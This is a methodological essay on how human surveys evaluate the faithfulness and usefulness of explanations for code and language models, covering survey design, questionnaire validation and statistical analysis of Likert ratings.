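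Developers' opinions can be wrong even about ordinary software, which is a problem for research on defect prediction, which tries to forecast which parts of a program contain faults. *Assessing Developer Beliefs* (2019) discusses a survey of practitioners with 395 responses and argues that researchers should test such beliefs against data from real projects. *Defect Reduction Planning (using TimeLIME)* (2020) presents a method for recommending changes that would reduce defects. It judges the recommendations by the projects' history rather than expert opinion, partly because earlier work with 564 Microsoft developers had found that their beliefs varied a lot and did not necessarily match the evidence from current projects. Developers see the consequences of defects in their daily work, but they rarely get comparable feedback about what a model relied on.

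### What the comparisons add

Palacio and colleagues divided their respondents into four groups. One saw code completions with no explanation, one saw the probability of each token in a plain row, and the other two saw ASTrust's tree, either a partial one for the generated code alone or a complete one for the whole program. The plain row served as the baseline, and 57% of the people who saw it agreed that the visualisation was useful for explaining the model's behaviour, compared with 42% for the partial tree and 50% for the complete one.

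The percentages imply groups of only six or seven, so these three figures correspond to four, three and three people. Differences this small can't show that the plain row was better, but the survey also doesn't support the idea that the trees were more useful. Palacio and colleagues nevertheless conclude that respondents viewed the trees most favourably. Their best evidence is that 57% found the partial tree easy to read and use, against 29% for the plain row. But only 17% said the same of the complete tree.

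They also conclude that the trees were the most effective for judging the model's reliability. Nobody who saw a tree called the model highly reliable, while 29% of those who saw the plain row did. But all four examples contained errors, so a display that made people distrust everything would have done just as well. Detecting the difference would have required examples with correct code.

WheaCha had a much clearer advantage over its baseline, which picked training examples by comparing whole functions. Each respondent rated both sets of examples, and WheaCha's scored about two points higher or more on every statement. This shows that data scientists do not give high marks to everything presented as an explanation. WheaCha might not beat a stronger baseline, because this one did not try to identify which part of a function the model had used, and its average scores of 1.2 to 2.1 suggest that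 respondents thought it was poor.

A comparison also has to isolate the feature that the researchers want to credit. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), software engineers worked with an AI system that recommended accepting or rejecting code changes. In one condition they saw only the recommendation, in another they also saw reasons, and in a third they saw reasons together with highlighted code and comments beside it. Trust was significantly higher with the full explanation than with the recommendation alone. The researchers suggest that this may be because the comments and highlights let people see quickly which code influenced the AI. But testing that idea requires comparing the full explanation with the reasons alone, and that difference was not significant, so the reasons may account for most of the increase in trust.

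In the Westermo survey, Jansson and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of specialised agents that divided up the investigation. For the first failure, the single agent's report got the higher median rating on all six qualities (correctness, reasoning, realism of the proposed fix, clarity, usefulness and trust), but the team's report got the higher ratings for the second. If the researchers had used only one failure, they would have found a clear winner that depended on which failure they picked. In the discussion afterwards, the practitioners generally saw no systematic difference between the designs, and one said that the researchers could have "randomized this completely" without anyone noticing.

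The reports were another source of random variation in the ratings. The researchers ran each design 30 times on each failure to measure its cost, speed and consistency, but the practitioners rated only one report for each combination of design and failure. Since the reports did not always reach the same conclusion, a different run might have received different ratings. Surveys of generated explanations rarely account for this. Valenzuela-Toledo and colleagues mention the same limitation and explain that rating several explanations of each failure would have made a 45-minute survey too long.

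Khati and colleagues acknowledge that their CodeQ survey had no baseline. They argue that the favourable response was still specific to their design, because several respondents found its categories helpful and thought token-level explanations were too detailed. Those comments are a reason to compare the two kinds of explanation, but they can't replace that comparison because nobody rated a token-level explanation alongside CodeQ's categories.

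### Useful for what, and to whom?

When researchers ask about specific uses, the answers differ widely. In the CodeQ survey, 89% agreed that the method could be useful for fine-tuning a model (training it further for a particular purpose), 84% for interpreting its output and 68% for choosing data. Only 56% agreed that it could be useful for debugging a model, and 22% disagreed. For code completion, 78% found the explanations informative, but only 52% found the diagrams easy to read. Respondents liked the idea of CodeQ more than the version they saw, which an average over all these questions would hide.

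These answers were also predictions, since the respondents had not fine-tuned or debugged anything with CodeQ. Khati and colleagues urge caution about claims that it would help in real work.

Wang and colleagues asked their data scientists to rate some statements as users of a model and one as its designer. As users, the data scientists gave an average of 3.9 to the statement that the system offered insight into how models work, but only 3.1 to the statement that they would feel comfortable using the model with these explanations. As designers, they gave 3.6 to the statement that the system would help them debug and improve the model.

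In interviews, people who had given especially low scores for comfort said that accurate explanations weren't very helpful when the model seemed to rely on almost random features of the text, and that they would still have to read the rest of the program themselves. This counts against the inference by Vitale and colleagues that people find faithful explanations directly useful, since these people accepted the explanations as accurate and still saw little use for them. But a low score for comfort may also mean that the explanation worked. If a model chooses names based on superficial features of the text, its users should feel uncomfortable, and its designer has learned what to fix.

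Usefulness also depends on what the reader already knows. The Westermo ratings varied most on usefulness, which also received the most "strongly disagree" answers. The practitioners said the reports added little when a failure was simple or familiar, but could help with an unfamiliar one or help a less experienced colleague. They often valued the log entries a report cited as evidence, even when they rejected its conclusion, because the entries gave them a place to start. Someone could therefore reasonably rate a report low for correctness and high for usefulness.

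The GitHub Actions survey also found a difference between groups. Respondents who mainly worked with automated building and testing gave a median score of 4.5, while the others gave 3.2. The researchers suggest that familiarity with these systems makes people's views more uniform. People who deal with such failures every day may also have more use for an explanation, or can more easily fill in what it leaves out. The 31 respondents volunteered from among 811 invited developers, so people interested in the subject may be overrepresented in both groups.

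### Two readings of the same answer

The CodeQ and FeatureSHAP surveys both asked people whether they agreed with an explanation of a code model. Vitale and colleagues treated agreement as evidence that FeatureSHAP's highlights were faithful, while Khati and colleagues treated the limited agreement with CodeQ as evidence that the models reason differently from people.

A second measure supported this finding. Before seeing CodeQ's rationales, respondents had marked the tokens they considered responsible. The researchers compared the two sets using Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either. The similarity was 0.074 for code completion and 0.306 for test generation, where 1 would mean identical sets. Khati and colleagues call this a "meaningful divergence from expert reasoning" and connect it with their finding that one of the models relied more on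 superficial features of code, such as indentation, than on its logic.

Palacio and colleagues, several of whom also worked on CodeQ, come closer to the opposite view in the ASTrust paper. They write that an explanation is good when the model's categories closely match the ones people expect. By that standard, CodeQ's low similarity scores would count against it.

Since respondents judge an explanation by their own expectations and cannot see what the model did, there are four possible cases:

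| | The model relied on what developers expect | The model relied on something else |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation is faithful | Developers agree | Developers disagree |
| The explanation is unfaithful | Developers disagree | Developers agree if it happens to show what they expect, and otherwise disagree |

When an explanation matches what developers expect, researchers can conclude that it is faithful only if they already know that the model relied on those things. They also need to know that an explanation is faithful before they can conclude from a mismatch that the model reasons differently from developers.

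Each reading also weakens the other. Suppose Khati and colleagues are right that code models often rely on things a developer would ignore, as the mismatch that Kou and colleagues found between programmers and six models also suggests. Then faithful highlights should often look wrong to developers, and a method whose highlights they consistently agree with deserves some suspicion. The models in the CodeQ survey were much smaller and older than GPT-4.1-nano, the model behind FeatureSHAP's highlights, so the mismatch may be smaller there, but a survey of agreement can't establish whether it is.

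Khati and colleagues assume that CodeQ's rationales are faithful. They argue that this is true by design, because the chosen tokens are enough to reproduce the model's prediction. The "addItem" example in the WheaCha paper is a good objection to this kind of argument. A line that merely writes "Add item" to a log was enough, by itself, to make the model predict the right name. Yet deleting that line from the full function barely changed the model's probabilities, so the line was not necessary for the prediction. CodeQ looks only for tokens that are enough to produce the prediction, so it could select a line like this one. Khati and colleagues also had to train their models further on inputs with missing words so that the models could handle partial inputs, and the rationales describe these adjusted models rather than the originals.

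A sensible answer could also get a low similarity score. When one of the models wrote "else", CodeQ's rationale included "if", as a programmer would expect, but also at least six other tokens, among them "self", an equals sign and a line break. A respondent who marked only "if" would have scored no more than 1/7, or 0.14. Eight of the ten outputs in the survey were wrong, and it is hard to say which tokens are responsible for a mistake you wouldn't have made, so some of the mismatch may come from respondents' guesses.

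For code completion, respondents' own choices had almost nothing in common with CodeQ's, yet 53.6% agreed with the rationales once they saw them. The rationales may have raised good points that respondents had overlooked, or people may just find it easy to accept an explanation they are shown. Either way, agreeing with an explanation after seeing it is a much weaker test than choosing the same tokens independently. The FeatureSHAP survey used only the weaker test, since its respondents saw the highlight before they gave an opinion.

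A perturbation test could supply the missing evidence when a developer and CodeQ pick different tokens. If deleting the developer's tokens changes the model's output more, CodeQ probably misidentified the tokens the model relied on. If deleting CodeQ's tokens changes it more, the model probably does rely on different tokens than the developer.

### What practitioners say they want

Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 people who had worked on explaining language-processing models, most in industry and the rest at universities. They asked what makes an explanation useful. The interviewees' two main requirements were faithfulness and simplicity. One researcher wanted an explanation to be faithful "so that it actually reflects what the model does", and others wanted a straightforward explanation that they could understand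 in context.

The interviewees were much less positive than most of the survey respondents. Of the 15, 11 (73%) said the methods they used were not sufficient for their goals. All of them had used methods that work by changing the input, mainly SHAP, which, like FeatureSHAP, is based on Shapley values, and the related LIME. The sample is small and the interviews ended in September 2024, so the figure is weak evidence about newer methods. But the difference from the favourable surveys makes sense, because the interviewees were judging tools they had used against their own goals, while most survey respondents were judging a new method from a few examples and often had to imagine how they would use it.

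The two requirements can conflict, because a simple explanation has to leave out many small influences. What counts as simple also depends on the audience. The interviewees reported that explanations that made sense to them could be unclear to clients or project partners.

They also had trouble checking whether their first requirement was met. Several said they lacked agreed measures of an explanation's quality, or benchmarks for comparing methods. Some proposed judging explanations against datasets in which people have written or marked the correct reasons. This would make evaluation easier, but it would test plausibility rather than faithfulness, because such datasets record the reasons people would give.

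## How should the questions be written and the answers analysed?

In interviews with Dhaini and colleagues, several practitioners said they lacked agreed measures of an explanation's quality. Questionnaires for rating explanations exist, and researchers have tested some more thoroughly than the questions in the FeatureSHAP survey. But they measure related properties, such as satisfaction, so a survey about faithfulness still needs its own questions.

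### Existing questionnaires

The Explanation Satisfaction Scale measures how well users feel they understand an AI system after seeing an explanation of it. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues published its eight statements in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018). Users rate each statement on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. One is about usefulness: "This explanation of how the [tool] works is useful to my goals." The others cover understanding, general satisfaction, detail, completeness, how to use the tool, how accurate it is, and when to trust it. Hoffman and colleagues intended the scale for people who had already used the system, whereas the FeatureSHAP respondents only looked at finished examples.

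None of the eight statements is about faithfulness. The one about accuracy concerns whether the explanation shows how accurate the tool is, so a user can agree with it even if the explanation gives a false account of how the tool reached its answer.

Fahland, Fournier and colleagues (2024), in *How well can a large language model explain business processes*, built a scale that includes "fidelity", which sounds closer to faithfulness. They had GPT-4 explain business events, such as a pizza arriving late or a parking fine taking a long time to process. The scale divides perceived fidelity into completeness (all the relevant information is there), soundness (the explanation is truthful) and causability (it gives the reasons for the event), and perceived interpretability into clarity, compactness and comprehensibility. It has three statements for each of these six qualities, each with seven possible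 answers.

*Selecting the Right LLM for eGov Explanations* (Limonad, Fournier and colleagues, 2025) reused the scale for tax refunds and quotes one of the original statements: "The explanation encompasses all aspects and outcomes related to the condition." The "condition" is the event, such as the late pizza. Fidelity on this scale therefore means a correct account of the event, and a high rating gives no information about how GPT-4 produced that account. Respondents could at least judge this kind of fidelity, because the researchers showed them a correct explanation for comparison. Fahland and colleagues left usefulness out because they did not consider it a property of the explanation itself.

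The Technology Acceptance Model, a theory of why people adopt new technology, has a well-known set of questions about perceived usefulness. *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Davis, 1989) treats perceived usefulness as a person's belief that a system would improve their performance at work. The questionnaire has six statements about usefulness and six about ease of use. The first, reproduced in MeasuringU's *Measuring Usefulness*, is that using the product would enable the respondent "to accomplish tasks more quickly". Researchers could adapt it for a survey like FeatureSHAP's: "Using these highlights would enable me to review generated code more quickly."

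Davis found that perceived usefulness correlated at 0.63 with how much people said they used a system and at 0.85 with how much they predicted they would use it. Usefulness ratings are therefore informative about adoption, but less so about performance, since both figures compare people's opinions with their own reports.

### From a pool of statements to a scale

To validate a scale, researchers collect evidence that its items measure the intended property. In *Perceived System Predictability*, for example, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) set out to measure how predictable an AI system feels to its users. They began with 60 candidate statements drawn from theory and interviews, and dropped 21 after six experts rated each statement for relevance and clarity.

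Next, 20 people rated the remaining statements, put each one into their own words and explained their ratings. Some said they felt neutral but had chosen 5 on a seven-point scale, where the middle is 4, so the researchers labelled every point in words. After further cuts, 200 people rated the last 12 statements, and the researchers kept six, including "I can tell which responses the system will likely give."

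Schuff and colleagues then used factor analysis to find items whose answers rise and fall together and to estimate how many underlying properties could produce the pattern. They had expected three aspects of predictability, but a model with one property fitted the answers nearly as well as a model with three, so they recommend a single overall score.

If a survey measures faithfulness and usefulness separately, the faithfulness items should load on one factor and the usefulness items on another. If they all load on the same factor, respondents are probably expressing a general opinion of the explanation. The FeatureSHAP survey can't show which is the case, because it had only one faithfulness item per example.

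Schuff and colleagues also checked that the scores reflected real differences. They invented five versions of a simple system that sorted coloured shapes into two classes. Some versions were more predictable than others, and the scores differed broadly as expected. The same check on a perceived-faithfulness scale would require explanations whose faithfulness the researchers already knew.

Hoffman and colleagues did much less testing. They showed nine draft statements to 35 people at a research meeting and kept those that more than half considered essential or useful. Eight volunteers then used the scale to rate good and deliberately bad explanations. The good ones averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30, a large difference that fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The published scale has eight five-point items and a maximum total of 40, so the volunteers must have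 used a different version or a different scoring method.

### Cronbach's alpha

Researchers usually check whether the items in a scale belong together with Cronbach's alpha, which Lee Cronbach developed in 1951. As *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha* explains, it measures internal consistency, meaning how closely the answers to the items are related. The formula is

α = K / (K − 1) × (1 − Σσᵢ² / σ_T²)

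Here K is the number of items, σᵢ² is the variance of the answers to item i (a measure of how much people differ on it), and σ_T² is the variance of people's total scores. Suppose four people answer three usefulness items:

| Person | Understanding the output | Checking it | Deciding what to do | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
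| Variance | 1.25 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 11.25 |

The item variances add up to 4.25, so α = 3/2 × (1 − 4.25/11.25) = 0.93. Alpha is high because people who gave one item a high mark also gave the others high marks, which spreads out the totals. If the answers to the three items were unrelated, the variance of the totals would be 4.25 and alpha would be 0.

The business-process scale had an alpha of 0.81 for fidelity and 0.80 for interpretability. The three compactness items had an alpha of 0.49, below Fahland and colleagues' minimum of 0.6. Hoffman and colleagues report 0.86 for the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, and *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.75 for the same scale among 196 people. An alpha for the three usefulness questions in the FeatureSHAP survey would help to show whether they belong in one score.

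*Assessing behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia*, a review of medical scales, warns that an alpha above 0.90 may mean that the items repeat one another. Adding items also raises alpha, even when the scale mixes unrelated properties. In the review's example, a scale that covers three unrelated properties with weakly related items has an alpha of 0.28 with six items and 0.64 with 18.

Even a scale that measures a single property may measure the wrong one. Suppose a survey has three statements, "The highlighting makes sense", "The highlights are where I would expect them" and "The highlighting looks right". People would probably answer all three alike, so Cronbach's alpha would be high. It would be just as high if the researchers called the total "faithfulness", even though the scale measures plausibility.

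Schuff and colleagues' scale has an alpha of 0.96, but their second experiment shows that reliable ratings of how predictable a system feels can differ from how well people predict it. Participants saw a simple system classify restaurant reviews as positive or negative, then predicted its output for new sentences. Explanations changed how predictable the system felt but not how often people predicted it correctly. Making the system more random led to worse predictions but did not make it feel less predictable.

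The scores were still related to correct predictions, and the scale measured a feeling, as its designers intended. It would be a mistake to use the scale in place of a prediction test, and a similar mistake to use a perceived-faithfulness score in place of a test on the model, however high the score's alpha.

Other attitudes can also affect the answers. When Fahland and colleagues had judges sort the draft statements by topic, a third put one of the soundness statements under trust. In the survey, people who trusted the language model more gave its explanations higher fidelity ratings in all three business examples. They may have trusted the model because its explanations seemed sound, or rated them as sound because they already trusted the model.

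### Four faults in the wording

| Fault | Weak item | Better item |
|---|---|---|
| It is about the right answer instead of the model | The highlighted lines are the most important lines in this function. | The model relied on the highlighted lines when it wrote this summary. |
| It suggests an answer | How much did the highlighting help you check the code? | Did the highlighting make the code easier or harder to check, or neither? |
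| It combines two questions | The explanation is accurate and helps me review the code. | Two items, one on accuracy and one on reviewing code |
| It invites agreement | Do you agree that the highlighting shows what the model relied on? | How much of what the model relied on does the highlighting show? (None, some, most, all, I can't tell) |

The word "important" is risky in these surveys because a line of code can be important to the function, to the programmer or to the model's output. Most programmers have far more practice judging the first two.

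The suggestive question in the table resembles one in the FeatureSHAP survey, where respondents rated how much the highlighting helped them understand the output, from "not at all" to "completely". The lowest answer meant only that the highlighting had not helped, so respondents could not report that it had misled them.

Double questions are common even in published scales. The trust scale that Hoffman and colleagues recommend alongside their satisfaction scale includes an item combining the claims that the tool is very reliable and that it is always correct. Someone who considers the tool reliable but not perfect has no good answer. Researchers also copy such items from one study to the next. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) did so in an experiment with 15 people.

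Some people tend to agree with any statement they read, perhaps out of politeness or to finish quickly. All eight statements in the Explanation Satisfaction Scale are favourable, so a person who strongly agrees with everything gets the maximum score. This tendency also raises alpha, because it makes the answers to different statements more alike.

The traditional remedy is to include some unfavourable statements and reverse their scores. The draft of the Explanation Satisfaction Scale included one about irrelevant details, but many of the 35 reviewers found it confusing and Hoffman and colleagues dropped it. A question that offers specific answers, like the last one in the table, avoids the problem without making anyone disagree with a negative statement.

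### Rewriting a faithfulness question

The faithfulness question in the FeatureSHAP survey was, in substance, "Do you agree that the most strongly highlighted parts are the most important ones behind the summary?" We can improve it in four steps, using the "create_instance" function as an example.

1. Replace "important" with something that could happen to the model's output: "Do you agree that deleting the most strongly highlighted parts would change the model's summary the most?"
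2. Compare two particular lines, since a respondent may think that one dark highlight is right and another is wrong: "Do you agree that deleting the function's name would change the model's summary more than deleting the request to the cloud service?"
3. Remove the invitation to agree: "Which deletion would change the model's summary more, the function's name or the request to the cloud service?"
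4. Add the answers "about the same" and "I can't tell".

The last answer matters because the original question gave people who didn't know no way to say so. They probably chose 3, the middle of the scale, so the median of 3 for the second code-generation highlight may reflect respondents' doubts about the highlight or about their own ability to judge it.

The new question is a concrete measure of perceived faithfulness. People who choose the darker line after seeing the highlighting presumably believe what it shows. Unlike the original question, the new one also lets the researchers check whether that belief is correct, by deleting each line and running the model again.

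Each question covers only one pair of lines, so a survey would need several questions for every highlight. Each question also defines influence by deletion, which is only one way to test it. Researchers who want a general opinion can still ask how well the highlighting shows what the model relied on, as long as they report the answers as perceived faithfulness.

### Are ratings numbers?

The simplest summary of a set of ratings is the median, the middle answer when all the answers are in order. With 37 respondents, it is the 19th answer. The median suits ordered categories because it doesn't depend on the distances between them, but very different sets of answers can have the same median. If 18 people answer 1 and 19 answer 4, the median is 4, just as it is when 19 answer 4 and 18 answer 5. A survey should therefore report how many people gave each answer.

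Many researchers average Likert ratings, and Syiem and Velloso describe the dispute over this practice. Likert himself added up or averaged the items in a scale. Critics argue that averaging ordered categories can't turn them into measurements with equal steps. Defenders argue that scores from several items can be treated as such measurements because the usual statistical methods are robust.

There is less disagreement about single items. *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024) cites an analysis by Liddell and Kruschke showing that treating a single item as a measurement can produce false positives, miss real effects and reverse the direction of an effect.

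Researchers often assume, without saying so, that ordered categories can be treated as measurements. Syiem and Velloso reviewed 94 papers from a leading conference on human-computer interaction and found that 319 of 527 statistical tests relied on this assumption. In 154 of those 319 tests, the researchers had used methods that many people think avoid it.

One of these methods, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, subtracts one of a person's ratings from the other and ranks the differences. It therefore treats a change from 1 to 3 as bigger than a change from 4 to 5, which is right only if the steps between ratings are comparable. Vitale and colleagues used this test for their noise scores, where subtraction makes sense, but the test would be harder to justify for their survey ratings.

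The choice of method doesn't always change the result. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) analysed experts' ratings of simulated counselling sessions both as numbers and as ordered categories, and the results were in the same direction. Running both analyses seems sensible for scales with several items. For a single item like the FeatureSHAP faithfulness question, the ordinal analysis should be the main one.

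Syiem and Velloso recommend ordinal regression, which assumes that each person's opinion lies on a continuous scale that nobody can observe, and that cutpoints divide this scale into the possible answers. Suppose 10% of people rate a highlight 1, 15% rate it 2, 25% rate it 3, 30% rate it 4 and 20% rate it 5. If the underlying opinions follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the cutpoints are at −1.28, −0.67, 0 and 0.84. The first is at −1.28 because 10% of the distribution lies below that value. The method does not need equal steps between answers, and in this example the range of opinions that leads to a 4 is wider than the range that leads to a 3.

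The model then estimates how far a different highlight shifts people's opinions:

P(rating ≤ k) = Φ(τₖ − β)

Here τₖ is the cutpoint above answer k, β is the shift, and Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a value. If a second highlight moves opinions up by 0.5, the share of 5s rises from 20% to about 37%, and the share of 1s falls from 10% to about 4%. The model estimates the size of the shift from shares like these. This simple form assumes that the second highlight moves everyone's opinions without changing how much they vary.

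### Several ratings from each person

The 37 people in the FeatureSHAP survey each rated six highlights, which makes 222 faithfulness ratings. These ratings aren't independent, because a generous person may give high marks to all six highlights. Ratings of the same highlight are also related, because they all depend on its strengths and weaknesses.

A mixed model handles this by estimating a separate adjustment for each person and each highlight:

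P(rating ≤ k) = Φ(τₖ − β − person − highlight)

The statistical model gives a generous respondent a positive adjustment, so that their generosity isn't counted as highlight quality. But this adjustment can't make up for having only six highlights. Adding respondents gives a more precise estimate of what people think of those six, but does little to help predict what they would think of the next highlight FeatureSHAP produces.

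The number of ratings also limits how small a difference a comparison can detect. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) simulated surveys of language-model outputs using estimates from real ratings. A typical design, with three people rating each of 100 items, was too small to reliably detect a difference of 5% of the scale's range (0.2 points on a five-point scale). Detecting it took ten or more ratings per item, even when the ratings varied relatively little.

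Researchers should also report how far people agree with one another. The percentage of matching answers is misleading when most ratings are favourable. Suppose two people each give a favourable rating to 90% of highlights, chosen at random. They will still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

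If the two people actually agree 91% of the time, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5, which is much less impressive than 91%. For ratings on an ordered scale, researchers can use a weighted kappa, which counts a disagreement between 4 and 5 as smaller than one between 1 and 5.

Two developers can disagree about how useful a highlight is and both be right if their needs differ. If they disagree about how faithful it is, at least one of them is wrong, because they are judging the same highlight for the same model. Agreement about faithfulness doesn't show that they are right, because they may share a mistaken expectation.

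### What "no significant difference" means

A significance test estimates how surprising the data would be if there were no real difference. A non-significant result means the data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a large one. Such a result is more likely when a survey has fewer people.

Newen and colleagues compared two groups who rated explanations of image classifiers. One group saw only accuracy figures, and the other also saw a picture of where the classifier was uncertain. The two groups' average satisfaction differed by 0.109 points on a five-point scale. The p-value was 0.248, above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the researchers concluded that there was no difference.

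An equivalence test would have been a better basis for that conclusion. Before seeing the data, researchers choose the largest difference they would ignore. They then test whether they can rule out anything larger, usually by checking whether a 90% confidence interval lies entirely within that limit. The figures Newen and colleagues report give an interval of about −0.05 to 0.26, so the test would show that the two groups were equivalent with a limit of 0.3 points, but not with a limit of 0.2.

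Vitale and colleagues also relied on a non-significant result, with no test or p-value named alongside it, to infer that people found faithful explanations directly useful. Even a well-designed equivalence test would not support this inference, because it would compare the levels of the faithfulness and usefulness ratings, not whether the two are linked.

### Equal ratings without a link

Suppose four people rate the same highlight:

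| Rater | Faithfulness | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 5 |
| D | 3 | 5 |
| Median | 4 | 4 |

The faithfulness and usefulness ratings have the same distribution, with two 5s and two 3s each, and therefore the same median and average, so a test for a difference would find none. But everyone who rated the highlight 5 for faithfulness rated it 3 for usefulness.

The faithfulness and usefulness ratings are perfectly negatively correlated. The faithfulness ratings differ from their average by +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the usefulness ratings differ from theirs by −1, −1, +1 and +1. Multiplying each pair and adding the results gives −4. Dividing by √(4 × 4), which measures the spread of the two sets of ratings, gives a correlation of −1. A rank correlation, which uses only the order of the ratings, is also −1. With 400 people in the same pattern, an equivalence test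 would confirm that the two averages were practically equal, but the correlation would still be −1.

Two sets of ratings can also differ in level and still be perfectly correlated. If four people rate faithfulness 5, 4, 3 and 2 and usefulness 4, 3, 2 and 1, usefulness is always one point lower, but the correlation is +1. With enough people, the difference in levels would be highly significant. So Vitale and colleagues could not have learned whether the ratings were linked by testing for a difference between them, whether or not the result was significant.

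The second code-generation highlight scored poorly on faithfulness, and its median usefulness rating also differed from the usual one. If that rating was lower than usual, faithfulness and usefulness may have fallen together, but six highlights are too few to establish a pattern.

The individual ratings could also show whether respondents who rated one highlight as more faithful than another rated it as more useful too. Comparing ratings within each respondent would prevent generous respondents from creating a correlation by giving high marks for everything.

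A positive correlation between ratings can have more than one cause. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), people rated explanations in 30 scenarios for qualities such as completeness, consistency and trust. Most of the ratings rose and fell together. This may be because good explanations have several good qualities at once, or because people form one general impression and use it to answer every question.

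But people don't always rate every quality alike. In Fahland and colleagues' parking-fine example, one group rated its explanation higher on average for interpretability than the other group did (3.6 against 2.6) but lower for fidelity (3.2 against 3.7), although the fidelity difference was not significant. A survey with several items for each property might detect when ratings diverge like this. If faithfulness and usefulness ratings did turn out to be linked in the FeatureSHAP data, that would mean people who believe a highlight also say it helps them, which could be just as true when the highlight is wrong.

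## Can people tell whether an explanation is faithful?

Even a survey with clear questions and careful analysis can fail if its respondents have no way of knowing the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg think every survey about faithfulness has this problem. In one of their guidelines, they advise researchers not to use human judgements of an explanation's quality to evaluate its faithfulness. If they are right, rewording the FeatureSHAP survey's first question could not have made it a measure of faithfulness.

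### The argument against asking people

Jacovi and Goldberg give the argument in a few lines. Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. To judge whether an explanation is faithful, a person has to compare it with what the model did.
2. Anyone who understood what the model did would not need an explanation.
3. The people who rate explanations do need them, so they don't understand what the model did.
4. They can't make the comparison, so they judge by how convincing the explanation is.
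5. Their ratings therefore measure plausibility.

The argument is weakest where it claims that anyone able to judge an explanation would not need it, partly because people can still judge explanations they don't need. For example, a researcher who builds a small model around a known rule can mark explanations of that model right or wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg reply that we can't get correct explanations to compare with either, for much the same reason. That is a fair description of large language models.

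Understanding also comes in degrees. Suppose a developer sees a highlight that gives the last requirement in a prompt almost no credit. She deletes the requirement, runs the model again and gets the same code. She has good evidence that the highlight is right about that requirement, but she still needs the explanation because she doesn't know which of the prompt's other seven parts mattered. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, and it would be odd if knowledge of it were all or nothing.

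They could reply that the developer is running a perturbation test by hand, which their guidelines allow, and that her opinion adds nothing to the result. I think that reply is correct, but it narrows the argument. The argument is still strong against ratings from people who see only an input, an output and an explanation, but it is much weaker against ratings from people who have watched the model respond to different inputs.

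### Which sentence made the difference?

Reasoning models write out a series of steps before they answer, and readers often take this text as an account of how the model reached its answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people could tell which sentence in such a text had influenced a later one. This is easier than judging the whole text, but a reader who can't do it has little basis for calling the text faithful.

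The researchers found the correct answers by experiment. They took texts that two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, had written while solving 15 school-level maths problems. In each text they picked a target sentence, deleted one earlier sentence, left everything else in place, and had the model write the target again. If the new sentence differed in meaning, the deleted sentence had influenced it. In symbols, sentence c influences sentence t if

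M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) ≉ M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without s_c)

where q is the problem, M is the next sentence the model writes, and ≉ means "does not have the same meaning as".

The models always chose the most probable next token, so random variation could not change the sentence. A separate language model rated the similarity of the old and new sentences from 0 to 10. Levy and colleagues counted 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and left out everything in between. They checked 200 sentences by hand and found no mistakes in the ratings.

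They then gave 50 multiple-choice questions to 80 people with at least a bachelor's degree. Each question showed the problem, the text up to the target, and four marked sentences, exactly one of which had influenced the target. As a hint, it also showed how the target would begin without that sentence.

One question used a problem about a man who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." Most readers would probably pick the option that restated the problem, including the 60 metres. The correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that remark, the model started its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find". Deleting the restatement changed nothing, presumably because the problem itself still gave the distance.

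On average, people chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Over 50 questions, that is about two extra correct answers. Scores ranged from 12% to 48%, and people who spent longer on a question were no more likely to get it right.

The average combines two very different results. People got 37.8% right on DeepSeek-R1's texts, clearly better than guessing, but only 20.9% on Qwen-3's. A score below the 25% expected from guessing means something in the Qwen-3 texts drew people towards the wrong sentences. Levy and colleagues describe the failure as universal, which is true of individuals, since nobody reached 50%, but understates the DeepSeek-R1 result. With only about 25 questions per model, though, the gap may partly reflect which sentences the researchers happened to choose.

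Pooling people's answers helped somewhat. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants agreed on which sentence had influenced the model, but they were usually wrong, choosing correctly on only 10 (40%). The paper's abstract gives 42%, but the introduction, results and discussion all give 40%, which must be right because 42% of 25 is not a whole number. Guessing would get about six right on average, but it would get at least 10 right about 7% of the time.

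I would be cautious about generalizing this result. The removal test detects any change in the next sentence, including a change in the order of the model's steps. Without "let me break this down", the model may well have used the same 60 metres in the same calculation one sentence later. Someone who takes influence to mean "the information this step needed" could reasonably choose the restatement. The instructions did define the task in terms of removal, but participants had no solved examples showing how these models react to it.

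Still, this is the kind of influence that a perturbation test measures, and people could barely detect it by reading. The wording of a reasoning text may be a poor guide in any case. *State over Tokens* (2025) cites several experiments in which models trained to write irrelevant reasoning text still gave accurate answers.

### Labels from experts

Despite the 2020 guideline, researchers still use human judgements as the standard for faithfulness. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts in language-model reasoning label more than 1,000 reasoning texts from four models as faithful or unfaithful. Other researchers can use the labels to test automatic methods of detecting unfaithful reasoning.

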